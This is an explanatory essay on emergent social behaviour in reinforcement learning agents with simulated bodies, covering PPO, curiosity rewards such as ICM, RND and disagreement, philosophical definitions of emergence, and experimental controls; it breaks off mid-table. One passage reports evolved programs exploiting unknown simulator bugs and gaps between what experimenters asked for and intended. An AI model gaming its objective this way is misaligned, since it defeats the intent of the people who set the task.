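# Emergent behaviour in reinforcement learning agents with simulated bodies and companions

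## How simulated agents learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Researchers have given agents simulated bodies, placed them in simulated worlds with other agents, and seen behaviour that the reward did not directly score. Some agents gathered into groups, some played with objects or used them as tools against opponents, and some stayed closer to companions of the colour they had grown up with than to strangers. Biologists want to know how little an animal must inherit to become social, and computer scientists want to know what else a reward produces besides the thing it measures. Both need to understand how the learning works to determine how much of the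 behaviour was learned and how much the researchers had built in.

### An agent in a room

One small example illustrates most of the ideas. An agent with a camera stands in a bare white room while a single companion moves about. The example simplifies a set-up from *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, in which Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) reared a bird-like agent alone in a white chamber with one moving object.

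The simulation runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, here a 96-by-96-pixel image, and responds with an action. Lee and colleagues let their agents move forward, move backward or stay put while rotating left, rotating right or not rotating, which makes nine possible actions. The simulator then moves the agent and the companion, calculates the reward, a single number, and draws the next image. After 1,000 steps the episode ends and the simulator places the agent at a new random position. In their first experiment, each agent's training lasted 1,000 episodes, or a million steps.

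The policy is the rule that turns an image into an action. It usually assigns a probability to each possible action. If the companion is at the left edge of the image, for example, the agent might rotate left 70% of the time and do something else the rest of the time. This randomness is useful because an agent that never tried anything new could never discover that another action brought more reward. At the start of training, the agent acts more or less at random, and it learns through changes to the policy's probabilities.

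Those changes aim at the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. If *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step on, and so forth, the agent maximises the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight and a reward 500 steps away less than 1 per cent. Suppose the companion is behind the agent. Each step of rotation costs 0.0005, a charge that Lee and colleagues did impose, and suppose (this figure is invented) that each step with the companion in view earns 0.01. Turning for 20 steps and then watching for 50 costs about 0.009 and brings in about 0.32, after discounting. With γ at zero only the immediate cost would count, and the agent would never learn to turn round.

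### Learning from pixels

A policy can use a deep neural network to apply what it learned from one image to similar ones, which a table with the right response to every image could not do. Such a table would also be impossibly large. The camera delivers 9,216 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be more than 10^2,700 possible images, almost none of which the agent would ever see. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights. In networks built for vision, the early layers respond to small local patterns and the later ones combine them. When the companion appears slightly further to the left, the network produces a similar output without a separate entry for that view.

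In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the first deep network to learn control directly from raw pixels through reinforcement learning. One design with the same settings learned seven video games from the screen and the score, beating all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. They also described a problem that anyone training an agent with a camera will face, which is that the agent's current policy determines the data it learns from next. If the policy favours moving left, most new experience comes from the left-hand side. Similarly, an agent in the white room that happens to face the wall learns mostly about the wall. This feedback can trap the agent in a poor habit or cause learning to break down.

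Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits this by changing the policy a little at a time. It works in rounds. The agent first acts under its current policy and stores what happened (2,560 steps' worth in the experiments by Lee and colleagues). For each stored action, the algorithm then estimates the advantage, which is how much more discounted reward followed than a learned value function predicted for that situation. Finally, PPO goes over the stored experience several times, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

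What distinguishes PPO is a limit on each round. The algorithm tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one. With the usual setting, it gains nothing by raising a good action's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad action's below 0.8. If "rotate left" had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well, PPO has a reason to raise it to 0.36 and no reason to go further until the agent has gathered fresh experience. In symbols, with *r* now standing for the ratio, *A* for the advantage and ε for the limit of 0.2, PPO maximises the average of

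min( *rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* )

where "clip" holds *r* inside the stated range. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, the limit cuts off gains but never hides losses: a change that has made a good action less likely still counts in full.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions with and without the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. The second average was negative because the version without the limit ended up far worse than random movement on one task. PPO has since become one of the most popular algorithms of its type, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). Lee and colleagues trained their agents with it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues also used it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*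 (2018) and found that it needed little tuning. PPO strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, and nothing in it refers to companions, groups or play.

Lee and colleagues tracked how closely their agents grouped during training, but ran the main tests only after learning had stopped. For these tests they fixed the network's weights, switched off the reward and let the agents act for 50 more episodes of 2,000 steps each. An agent that approaches a companion during a test gets no reward for it and is following a policy shaped by earlier rewards. Freezing a network before testing it is routine in machine learning. In simulations of animal learning, it also represents the end of the sensitive period, a stretch of early life in which many young animals form lasting attachments. The researchers choose when this period ends, and their choice can matter a lot. Lee and colleagues argue that if their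 agents continued learning, they would keep seeking out the unpredictable and would not show a lasting preference for the familiar.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

A reward can be extrinsic or intrinsic. The task sets an extrinsic reward. In the white room, for example, a researcher might give the agent one point for every step it spends within two metres of the companion. An agent that then follows the companion is doing what it was rewarded for. The researcher might instead use an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own learning, senses or internal state. One kind is a curiosity reward, which might give the agent points for images that it predicts badly, using a formula that does not mention a companion.

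An agent with no assigned task still maximises a reward. At every step, the agents of Lee and colleagues received a curiosity reward minus a movement penalty, which was 0.001 for going forward, 0.01 for going backward, 0.0005 for rotating and zero for standing still. The researchers chose these penalties and the factor of 0.1 by which they scaled the curiosity reward. So when a study reports that a behaviour was "not explicitly rewarded", it means that no term in the reward was specifically for that behaviour. The behaviour may still have produced plenty of reward. If following the companion keeps providing images that the agent cannot yet predict, it increases the curiosity reward, and PPO will strengthen it just as it would if the researchers had rewarded following directly.

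Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone and used the game score only to evaluate them. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agents' scores rose anyway. The more bricks the ball hit in a row, the more complicated the remaining pattern became and the more there was left to predict, so the agents scored points by following their curiosity. They also avoided losing, because a lost game brings back the intact wall, which they had seen many times. To make the test fair, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that training programs normally give when a game ends. That signal can reveal the task, because an agent that gets one point for every step it stays alive will do well at Breakout without any curiosity.

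Psychologists had separated the two sorts of motive long before. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) begins with Clark Hull, whose theory of the 1940s traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Whatever reduced a need acted as a reward. Some animal behaviour fitted this theory badly. Rats crossed electrified grids to explore new places, and Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no prospect of food. Harlow seems to have been the first to use the term "intrinsic motivation", in 1950. A learned association with food, which a follower of Hull might suggest, does not explain exploration well. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to form such an association, and exploring keeps its appeal when no food follows, whereas a learned association would fade.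 Robert White proposed in 1959 that exploration and play build competence, a general ability to deal with one's surroundings. Daniel Berlyne concluded that moderate levels of novelty, surprise and complexity make things interesting.

Jürgen Schmidhuber brought curiosity into reinforcement learning in 1991. He argued that the machinery for learning ordinary goals also works for curiosity and boredom, so a designer need only change where the reward comes from. Barto agrees about the machinery but not about the purpose of curiosity, which Schmidhuber thinks is to improve an agent's predictions of the world. Barto thinks it is to build skills for controlling the world, with prediction useful only as a means to control. Barto also came to doubt that extrinsic and intrinsic reward can be sharply separated. He places eating, which contributes to survival directly, on a continuum with play, which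 contributes by a long, uncertain route.

### Bodies, companions and worlds

In reinforcement learning, the agent is only the component that learns from reward, and Barto warns against picturing it as the whole animal. The limbs, the eyes and the machinery that computes the reward all belong to the environment. A researcher who changes the body therefore changes the environment in which the policy has to work.

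An embodied agent sees only what its camera captures, whereas older computer models of flocks treat each animal as a point that receives its neighbours' positions and follows fixed rules. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, gave their artificial fish a 140-degree field of view and let them rotate by about 2 degrees per step. A fish therefore has to turn for about 55 steps before it can see a companion directly behind it. The position of the eye may also affect the shape of a group. In McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, real zebrafish grouped both side by side and one behind the other, while the artificial fish mostly lined up front to back. The researchers thought the likely cause was that zebrafish have an eye on each side of the head, while the artificial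 fish had a single eye in front. Moving the camera would test this directly.

A simulator can also treat bodies as solid, so that an agent cannot pass through a wall or a neighbour, and a crowd can pack only so tightly. Handling contact can be a large part of what an agent has to learn. For example, Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run towards a target while being pelted with cubes, and to get up off the ground.

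Unlike walls and cubes, a companion may be learning too. Lee and colleagues put a moving object in with their solitary agent, but the object did not learn. Throughout the experiment, it picked an action at random, repeated it for ten steps and then picked another. In their group experiments, ten agents learned at once, each with its own network and random starting weights. Whatever one agent had learned about the others by episode 100 could be out of date by episode 500, and its own movements were part of what the others were trying to predict. McGraw and colleagues suggest that social partners are typically the least predictable things a newborn sees, in which case a curiosity reward would favour attending to them.

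These simulated worlds are sparse by an animal's standards, even the more detailed ones. The simplest one that Lee and colleagues built is a white cube with 60-metre sides and a lamp in the ceiling. Nearly all the change in the agent's view comes from its own movement or its companions. Their more natural scene has grass, trees and mountains around a fenced circle 21 metres across, so the agent must pick out its companions from a cluttered background. McGraw and colleagues copied laboratory fish tanks and later added ocean scenes. Sight is the agents' only sense, so they cannot smell, hear or feel water along their bodies. The artificial fish in the tanks swim on a flat plane, but zebrafish researchers often restrict real fish in a similar way, using shallow water to stop them from moving up and down.

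## What counts as emergent and what counts as built in

The artificial fish in those tanks swim on a flat plane because their designers put them on one, so that behaviour is built in. Their grouping is harder to judge. The program doesn't specify grouping, but it does include a field of view, a walled tank, moving companions and a reward that somebody chose. Any of these might bring the fish together with little help from learning. Built-in structure is anything the researchers supplied that already fixes or strongly favours the behaviour. Whatever that structure doesn't explain may count as emergent, depending on which of several definitions is used.

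### Flocks made from rules

The usual example of emergence in a simulation involves no learning. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, who worked in computer graphics, animated a flock by giving every bird the same three rules. Each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, turns towards the average heading of nearby birds and moves towards their average position. When the flock meets an obstacle, it splits, passes on both sides and rejoins, although none of the rules describes this behaviour.

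In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published a barer model. Their particles all move at the same constant speed. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a fixed radius, itself included, plus a random error:

θ(*t* + 1) = ⟨θ(*t*)⟩ + Δθ

Here θ is the direction of travel, the angle brackets mean the average over the neighbourhood, and Δθ is the error. The particles' alignment is the length of the sum of their velocities, divided by the number of particles times their speed. It is close to 0 if they travel in random directions and 1 if they all travel in the same direction. Alignment stays near 0 when the errors are large or the particles are sparse, but when the errors are small and the particles are dense enough, nearly all of them end up travelling in the same direction, which no one set in advance.

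Both programs have rules for how neighbours interact but none for the flock as a whole. Some features of the flock follow almost directly from these rules. Reynolds's birds bunch together because a rule moves each bird towards its neighbours, and the alignment rule makes it unsurprising that adjacent particles align. It is much less obvious that alignment will spread far beyond any one particle's neighbourhood, or that it will collapse when the errors are large enough.

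*Artificiality in Social Sciences* (Rennard, 2006) describes Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, whose rules build in less of the result. Agents of two colours live on a grid, and an agent with six to eight neighbours stays put if at least three of them share its colour. A thoroughly mixed grid can satisfy every agent, so their preferences do not require segregation, but slightly disturbing such a grid almost inevitably leads to it.

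### The surprise test

In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that researchers used the word "emergence" too freely, sometimes as an excuse for not finding out what had caused a result. They proposed a test, inspired by Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, that relies on an observer's judgement instead of a definition. The test has three conditions. First, a designer builds the system by describing local interactions in one language, L1. Second, an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in a different language, L2. Third, the causal link between the local interactions and the overall behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

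Ronald and colleagues judged that simulated wasps passed their test for emergence. Each wasp places bricks according to a lookup table of nearby brick patterns, and together the wasps build nests strikingly like real ones. A wall-following robot failed the test. It has one routine for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls, and the roboticist Luc Steels had called its wall following emergent because neither routine uses the idea of staying at an equal distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues replied that anyone who knows the two routines can work out what the robot will do. They thought Reynolds's flock clearly passed in 1987 but perhaps no longer did, since computer graphics had made the technique familiar.

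That last verdict shows the problem, because the birds had not changed. In *On Complexity and Emergence*, Standish (2001) points out that a property stops being surprising once the observer has recognised it. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collect 32 stories of evolving programs that surprised their makers, and define surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. They also warn that hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable an event was and so to discount someone else's surprise.

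One reply is that Ronald and colleagues care about how hard it remains, after some thought, to get from the language of design (L1) to the language of observation (L2), rather than about the initial surprise. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine an engineer who evolves a robot that clears 72 per cent of the rubbish from an office floor. The engineer knows every sensor and motor but still cannot explain the robot's strange routes, and is surprised again on every attempt. Ronald and colleagues also suggest that researchers might write down their expectations beforehand, which would at least make it possible to check whether they were surprised.

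Standish would drop the requirement of surprise but keep the two languages, calling a phenomenon emergent if the large-scale language has a basic concept for it and the small-scale language cannot express it. The observer chooses the languages, but not everything that follows from that choice is subjective. Two physicists who pick the same microscopic and macroscopic descriptions of a gas will agree on its entropy. *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics* (2008) makes the related point that observers choose their descriptions but some descriptions are objectively more adequate than others. The drawback of Standish's definition is that it probably readmits the wall-following robot as an example of emergence.

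Lasting surprise is too weak a test of emergence for agents that learn. Hardly anybody can read a behaviour off the weights of a deep network, and Ronald and Sipper accordingly call pattern-classifying neural networks and evolved robots emergent as whole classes. Because nearly every trained network passes, the test cannot distinguish an agent that came to seek company from one whose designers rewarded it for doing so. Ronald and Sipper make a more useful remark in passing. The fitness function, which serves as the reward in simulated evolution, is usually stated in L2, the language used to describe observed behaviour, and in such cases the designer has already named the outcome.

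### Outcomes that only a simulation can reveal

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines emergence without reference to an observer. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale rules and outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. In strong emergence, by contrast, the whole has causal powers that its parts cannot account for. Bedau finds no evidence that science needs the strong kind.

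His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows erratically and throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles into a stable state. As far as anyone knows, the only way to discover this is to run the game. If the rule were instead that every cell comes alive regardless of its neighbours, we could predict the outcome without running the game.

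For Bedau, a system's behaviour is weakly emergent only if no shorter derivation of it exists, whether or not anybody has found one. Even an imaginary calculator vastly faster than any human would have to go through the steps. If someone later finds a shortcut, it will show that the behaviour was never weakly emergent. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's 2013 objection that a definition based on what nobody can derive concerns knowledge and not the world. Bedau had answered similar charges in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), arguing that the complexity lies in the network of causes itself.

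In practice, weak emergence covers too much. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau discusses a variant of Life in which a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive. Every starting pattern soon shrinks to a few still or blinking shapes. Anyone who has watched a few runs can predict this, but Bedau still counts it as weakly emergent because the prediction comes from watching, not from a derivation.

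The same reasoning applies when a researcher rewards the agent in the white room for staying near its companion. Anyone who has used PPO will expect the agent to follow the companion. That expectation also comes from experience, so strictly by the definition, the agent's following behaviour is weakly emergent, even though the researcher effectively asked for it. Bedau would probably accept this, since he says that not all weak emergence is scientifically significant.

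### Descriptions that explain something

Bedau considers some cases significant because the large-scale description explains something that the small-scale history leaves out. In the Game of Life, a glider is a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally across the grid, and a glider gun is an arrangement of cells that keeps producing gliders. If an irregular mess of cells happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, the only explanation is the separate history of each cell. When a gun emits the same six gliders, the fact that it is a gun is a further explanation, which also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. The gun would have made more gliders if those six had been destroyed, and any other gun of the same type would have had the same effect. Similarly, if a transit strike pushes the density of cars past a critical level, the resulting traffic jam makes everybody late, whichever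 cars are on the road.

In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Carroll and Parola (2024) take the basic feature of emergence to be a large-scale theory that predicts accurately from much less data than the full microscopic description contains. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) offers one way to measure this, which is to divide the predictive information in a description by the memory needed to store its states, both in bits. Merging states that predict the same future leaves the predictive information unchanged and never increases the memory. The ratio rises only if the memory falls and the predictive information is above zero.

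Vicsek's flock fits this standard well, because the density and the size of the errors are enough to predict whether the particles will line up. The standard also suits learned behaviour. If agents still keep together after a researcher changes the random starting weights, the starting positions and the individuals, then "these agents cluster" predicts something that a list of their tracks would not. A group that forms in one lucky run is more like the accidental row of gliders. But a robust pattern can still be built in. Agents rewarded for standing together will do so reliably, and a simple large-scale theory will describe them very well.

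### When the agents learn the rules

Suppose a neural network and a reward replace Reynolds's three rules. Each agent then learns how to respond to its neighbours, and the designer specifies the system in terms of pixels, actions, a learning algorithm and a reward formula. There are now two steps to explain instead of one, because learning has to produce a policy in each agent, and those policies have to produce a pattern in the group.

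Researchers can build in the behaviour of individual agents and still learn something from the behaviour of the group. If they reward each agent for matching its neighbours' headings, the matching is built in, but it may still be a discovery that a hundred agents settle on a common direction. Individual behaviour can also emerge without a group. For example, an agent reared alone with one moving object may learn to approach it.

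Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, which is typical of physics and chemistry, many simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes from the inputs or surroundings, and a brain, an economy or a trained network extracts structure from them by adjusting its components one by one. If extensive training has in effect programmed a large-scale property, Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call it emergent.

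They list flocking as knowledge-in, because evolution in a complex environment shaped the rules that real birds follow. Reynolds's program looks more like knowledge-out, since it consists of identical birds and three short rules. The label depends on whether we start from the program or from the birds' ancestors. A learned flock is knowledge-in by definition, but the amount of knowledge that goes in can vary enormously, and researchers can control it. A language model trains on a vast body of text, much of it about the abilities that people later test. A white room with one moving object gives a network very little to copy, which is the best argument for rearing agents in such sparse environments.

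Krakauer and colleagues also want evidence that the network contains compact internal variables that account for the behaviour. By that standard, recordings of agents forming groups could not establish emergence on their own. The standard is reasonable for claims about what a single agent has learned, but it seems too strict for the second step, where the pattern lies between the agents and not in any one network.

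### Seven places where structure can enter

These criteria help to sort cases, but they give a researcher little idea where to look for built-in structure. The table lists seven places worth checking, with grouping as the example. The same list works for play or tool use.

| Where structure enters | How it could produce grouping | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A term pays for closeness, or for something that closeness brings | Retrain without that term, then with a reward unrelated to companions |
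| Senses | A narrow forward view favours following, or companions stand out from everything else | Move or widen the camera; make companions blend into the background |
| Body and action set | Bodies that turn slowly or block one another stay together once they meet | Give the same bodies to agents that act at random; change the available actions |
| World | Walls and corners collect agents | Change the size and shape of the space; test agents alone in it |
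| Companions | Companions do the approaching, or are the only things that move | Substitute a motionless companion, then a moving object that ignores the agent |
| Training schedule | Agents start side by side, or learning stops when grouping happens to be strong | Vary the starting positions; freeze the network at several times set in advance; report every run |
| Choice of measure | A cut-off or an index turns slight or accidental closeness into a "group" | Score untrained agents in the same way; add a second measure chosen in advance |

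The reward comes first because designers most often fool themselves about it. Lehman and colleagues describe a class of cases in which simulated evolution revealed a difference between what experimenters had asked for and what they thought they had asked for. In another class, the evolving programs exploited bugs that nobody knew about. A bug in the simulator counts as part of the world. For example, if a fault in the collision code let two bodies overlap and stick, a group could form for reasons unrelated to any animal.

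An ablation reruns an experiment with one ingredient removed or weakened, and its results are easy to overinterpret. If blind agents stop grouping, this shows that they need to see one another to group, not that the researchers built grouping into the eyes. Evidence that the behaviour persists without any learning does more to undermine a claim that it emerged through learning. The easiest useful control is therefore to test untrained agents, with random weights, in the same bodies and the same room. Any grouping they show cannot be a result of learning.

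Bedau (1997) reports an example of such a control from Norman Packard's model of evolving agents that search for resources. In one version, the mutation rate could itself evolve, and it fell to between roughly 0.001 and 0.01. Natural selection might have caused this, or the rate might have drifted there by chance. In control runs, the genes for the mutation rate changed at random without selection, and the rates drifted in no particular direction. The experimenters also scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333. The mutation rate rose sharply while the population had to evolve its behaviour again, then came back down. Together, these two results are much more convincing evidence of selection than the original fall.

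The choice of measure can affect whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues describe language models whose accuracy at three-digit addition was 1 per cent with six billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. Researchers later found that some such jumps became gradual when they used a more continuous measure of success, though others dispute how general this is.

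A study of grouping that counts only agents within two metres of each other runs the same risk, because a small, steady fall in distance could look like an abrupt change. The nearest neighbour index avoids the cut-off by dividing the average distance to the nearest companion by the distance expected under random placement. A value below 1 means clustering. But if every agent stays near the walls for reasons unrelated to the others, the index can fall without any attraction between them. Shuffled recordings can help distinguish attraction from a shared tendency to stay near the walls.

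No study is likely to test every combination of ingredients, because seven ingredients that are each present or absent make 128 combinations, and each would need several training runs. Researchers have to choose what to test, and a sensible choice is the ingredient that would most easily explain the result without learning.

### Emergent relative to a list

Whether a behaviour emerged is usually a matter of degree. For example, agents might form groups in four different programs. In the first, a rule moves each agent towards its neighbours. In the second, the agents learn, but they are rewarded for staying close together. The third uses a curiosity reward in a room where only companions move, and the fourth adds other moving objects that are just as hard to predict. The designer's choice of outcome contributes less to the grouping in each program than in the one before, and there is no obvious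 point at which the grouping stops being built in and becomes emergent.

Bedau also treats weak emergence as a matter of degree, since properties vary in how far one can derive them without a simulation. The verdict also depends on which small-scale and large-scale levels one has chosen. A claim that depends on such a choice can still be precise if people state the choice, as Standish's example of entropy shows. The claim that grouping emerged is incomplete until it lists what grouping emerged from, such as a curiosity reward, a forward-facing camera, nine actions and a walled room with moving companions. Another team can then test the claim by removing an item. These lists do not put all studies on a single scale. If one team does without walls and another without a movement penalty, there may be no fact about whose result is more emergent.

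The word "emergent" may be unnecessary once the list exists. Krakauer and colleagues observe that people who study adaptive systems often say "evolved", "trained" or "learned" instead, and they think that familiar ideas such as learning and compression adequately describe most of what is called emergence in language models. The word also has too many meanings. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the low-level principles. This definition uses Bedau's term but comes close to restoring the element of surprise that Bedau had removed. A reader who sees "emergent social behaviour" in an abstract cannot tell whether the researchers were surprised, had to run a simulation, found a useful large-scale description or left a term out of the reward.

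People have also used the word "emergent" for things they could not yet explain. Cooper (2011), in *Definability in the Real Universe*, recalls that the British philosopher C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that nobody could deduce the behaviour of common salt from the properties of sodium and chlorine, as far as anyone then knew. Within a few years, quantum mechanics was explaining much of chemistry, and the reputation of Broad's school never fully recovered. Joshua Epstein, who builds simulated societies, accused Bedau of trying to preserve a "mystery gap" between the small scale and the large in his definition of emergence.

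For single agents, "learned" seems a better word than "emerged". "The agent learned to approach its companion, and no term in the reward was for approaching" is longer than "approach emerged", but it is clearer and makes the behaviour less mysterious. "Learned" works less well for groups. If a hundred agents with learned policies settle on a common direction, no agent learned that direction, and the pattern belongs to the group. "Emerged" is still useful there, though anyone who uses it should also list what was built in.

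## How curiosity rewards work and why they can draw agents together

Lee and colleagues built a curiosity reward, among other things, into the agents they reared in a white room. Whether this reward favours companions depends on what its formula measures, and researchers have several formulas. All of them reward experiences that the agent has not yet mastered, and they differ mainly in how they treat things that no agent could master, such as static on a screen. A companion is a mixed case because its movements are only partly predictable.

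### The intrinsic curiosity module

The most direct approach is to reward prediction error. At every step, a network called a world model predicts what the agent will sense next, given its action, and the reward is the size of the error. The world model learns from the same experience as the policy, so its errors shrink wherever the agent spends a lot of time, and the agent has to look elsewhere for reward.

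Curiosity rewards work badly when the agent has to predict every pixel. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict exactly where each leaf will be, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps watching the leaves. A large-scale study by Burda and colleagues found that curiosity based on raw pixels did poorly in every environment where they compared it with the alternatives.

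Pathak and colleagues designed the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) to predict a short description of the next image instead. An encoder, φ, turns the image *s*ₜ at step *t* into a list of numbers called features:

*x*ₜ = φ(*s*ₜ)

The version that Lee and colleagues used reduces each image to 128 features. Two other networks work with these features alone. The inverse model, *g*, receives the features from before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took:

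*â*ₜ = *g*(*x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)

The forward model, *f*, receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features:

*x̂*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, multiplied by a scale that the researchers choose:

*r*ₜ = (η/2) ‖*x̂*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ₊₁‖²

Suppose there were only two features, with predicted values of 0.2 and 0.1 and actual values of 0.2 and 0.5. The squared distance would be 0.16, and with η at 1 the reward would be 0.08.

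The inverse model shapes the encoder but generates no reward. To guess the action, it needs features that record the effects of actions, such as the shift of the whole scene when the agent rotates. Fluttering leaves don't help with the guess, so the encoder isn't trained to record them, and anything missing from the features cannot cause a prediction error. The inverse model also rules out a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every image the same features and the forward model is always right. Lee and colleagues trained the three networks together, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse model's error and 0.2 on the forward model's.

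Pathak and colleagues sort everything that can change an agent's view into three kinds: things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a car someone else is driving), and things that do neither, such as moving leaves. They want the features to leave out only the third kind. Training an inverse model does not guarantee this, and Burda and colleagues warn that its features may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. They also tried a simpler encoder with random weights that never change. Curious agents using this encoder outscored a randomly acting agent in 70 per cent of Atari games, compared with 75 per cent for agents using an inverse model.

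### Novelty, disagreement and progress

Random network distillation (RND) does not predict the next step at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a target network, *h*, whose random weights never change. It turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce these numbers for the observations that the agent has met, and the reward is its remaining error:

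*r*ₜ = ‖*ĥ*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *h*(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖²

The target's outputs have no meaning of their own, but the predictor's error in matching them is a rough measure of unfamiliarity, because a neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs similar to those it was trained on. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on pictures of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of pictures of another digit. The more pictures of the other digit they included, the smaller the error on new pictures of it. RND therefore rewards an agent for seeing things unlike those it has seen before, whether or not it could have predicted them.

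Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train several forward models, five in their experiments. Each starts from different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

*r*ₜ = average over *i* of ‖*f*ᵢ(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *f̄*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)‖²

Here *f*ᵢ is one of the models and *f̄* is their average prediction. The models make similar predictions in situations they have all learned well and different ones in unfamiliar situations, so the agent goes where their predictions differ.

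This differs from prediction error when, for example, a companion steps one metre to the left or right at random. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the point in between, where the companion never goes. A single forward model will settle on that point, and its squared error will stay at 1 however long it trains. Five well-trained models will also settle on that point, but because their predictions agree, their variance, and therefore the reward, will be close to zero.

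Learning progress is a reward for improvement. Schmidhuber suggested it in 1991, but for a long time nobody knew how to compute it efficiently from images. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, compare the current world model with an older version whose weights lag behind. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, write the reward in a form equivalent to

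*r*ₜ = log ( *p*new / *p*old )

where *p*new and *p*old are the probabilities that the two versions gave to what actually happened. If the new version gave it a probability of 0.4 and the old one 0.2, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If both gave it 0.2, the reward is zero, even though neither predicted it well. A wall soon earns nothing because the model has no more to learn about it, and static earns nothing because the model never improves. The agent does best with things that it is currently learning to predict.

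Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to estimate how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this estimate minus the current error, so they don't need an older version of the model. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that comparing the current model with a single older one can give a negative reward even when the model has learned something. Using the expected earlier error avoids this.

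### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error may stay in front of a television showing random noise, because the noise is always new even though it teaches the agent nothing. Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study that a perfect world model would not solve this problem. The expected reward would then equal the entropy of what happens next, a measure of its randomness, so the agent would seek out the most random events it could find.

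They tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel. The agent had to find a goal in the furthest room, with curiosity as an additional reward. The television drastically slowed learning, though with enough training some agents still reached the goal consistently.

The ICM can ignore a television that the agent has no influence over, because the picture carries no information about the agent's actions. Pathak and colleagues noted in 2019 that the ICM fails when the agent holds the remote control. A change of picture is then evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the encoder to represent the screen. The same problem can arise without randomness. The researchers describe a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose motion follows ordinary physics but is so hard to predict that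 the robot might never move on to another object.

In their paper on RND, Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too little experience, randomness, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. RND should remove the second because the target network always gives the same output for the same image, and the third because the predictor can have a similar design to the target. But static keeps producing images the predictor has not seen, and Keller and colleagues group RND with the ICM as methods that get stuck on noise.

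Hou and colleagues measured how much noise harms exploration, using a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many cells the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative loss |
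|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
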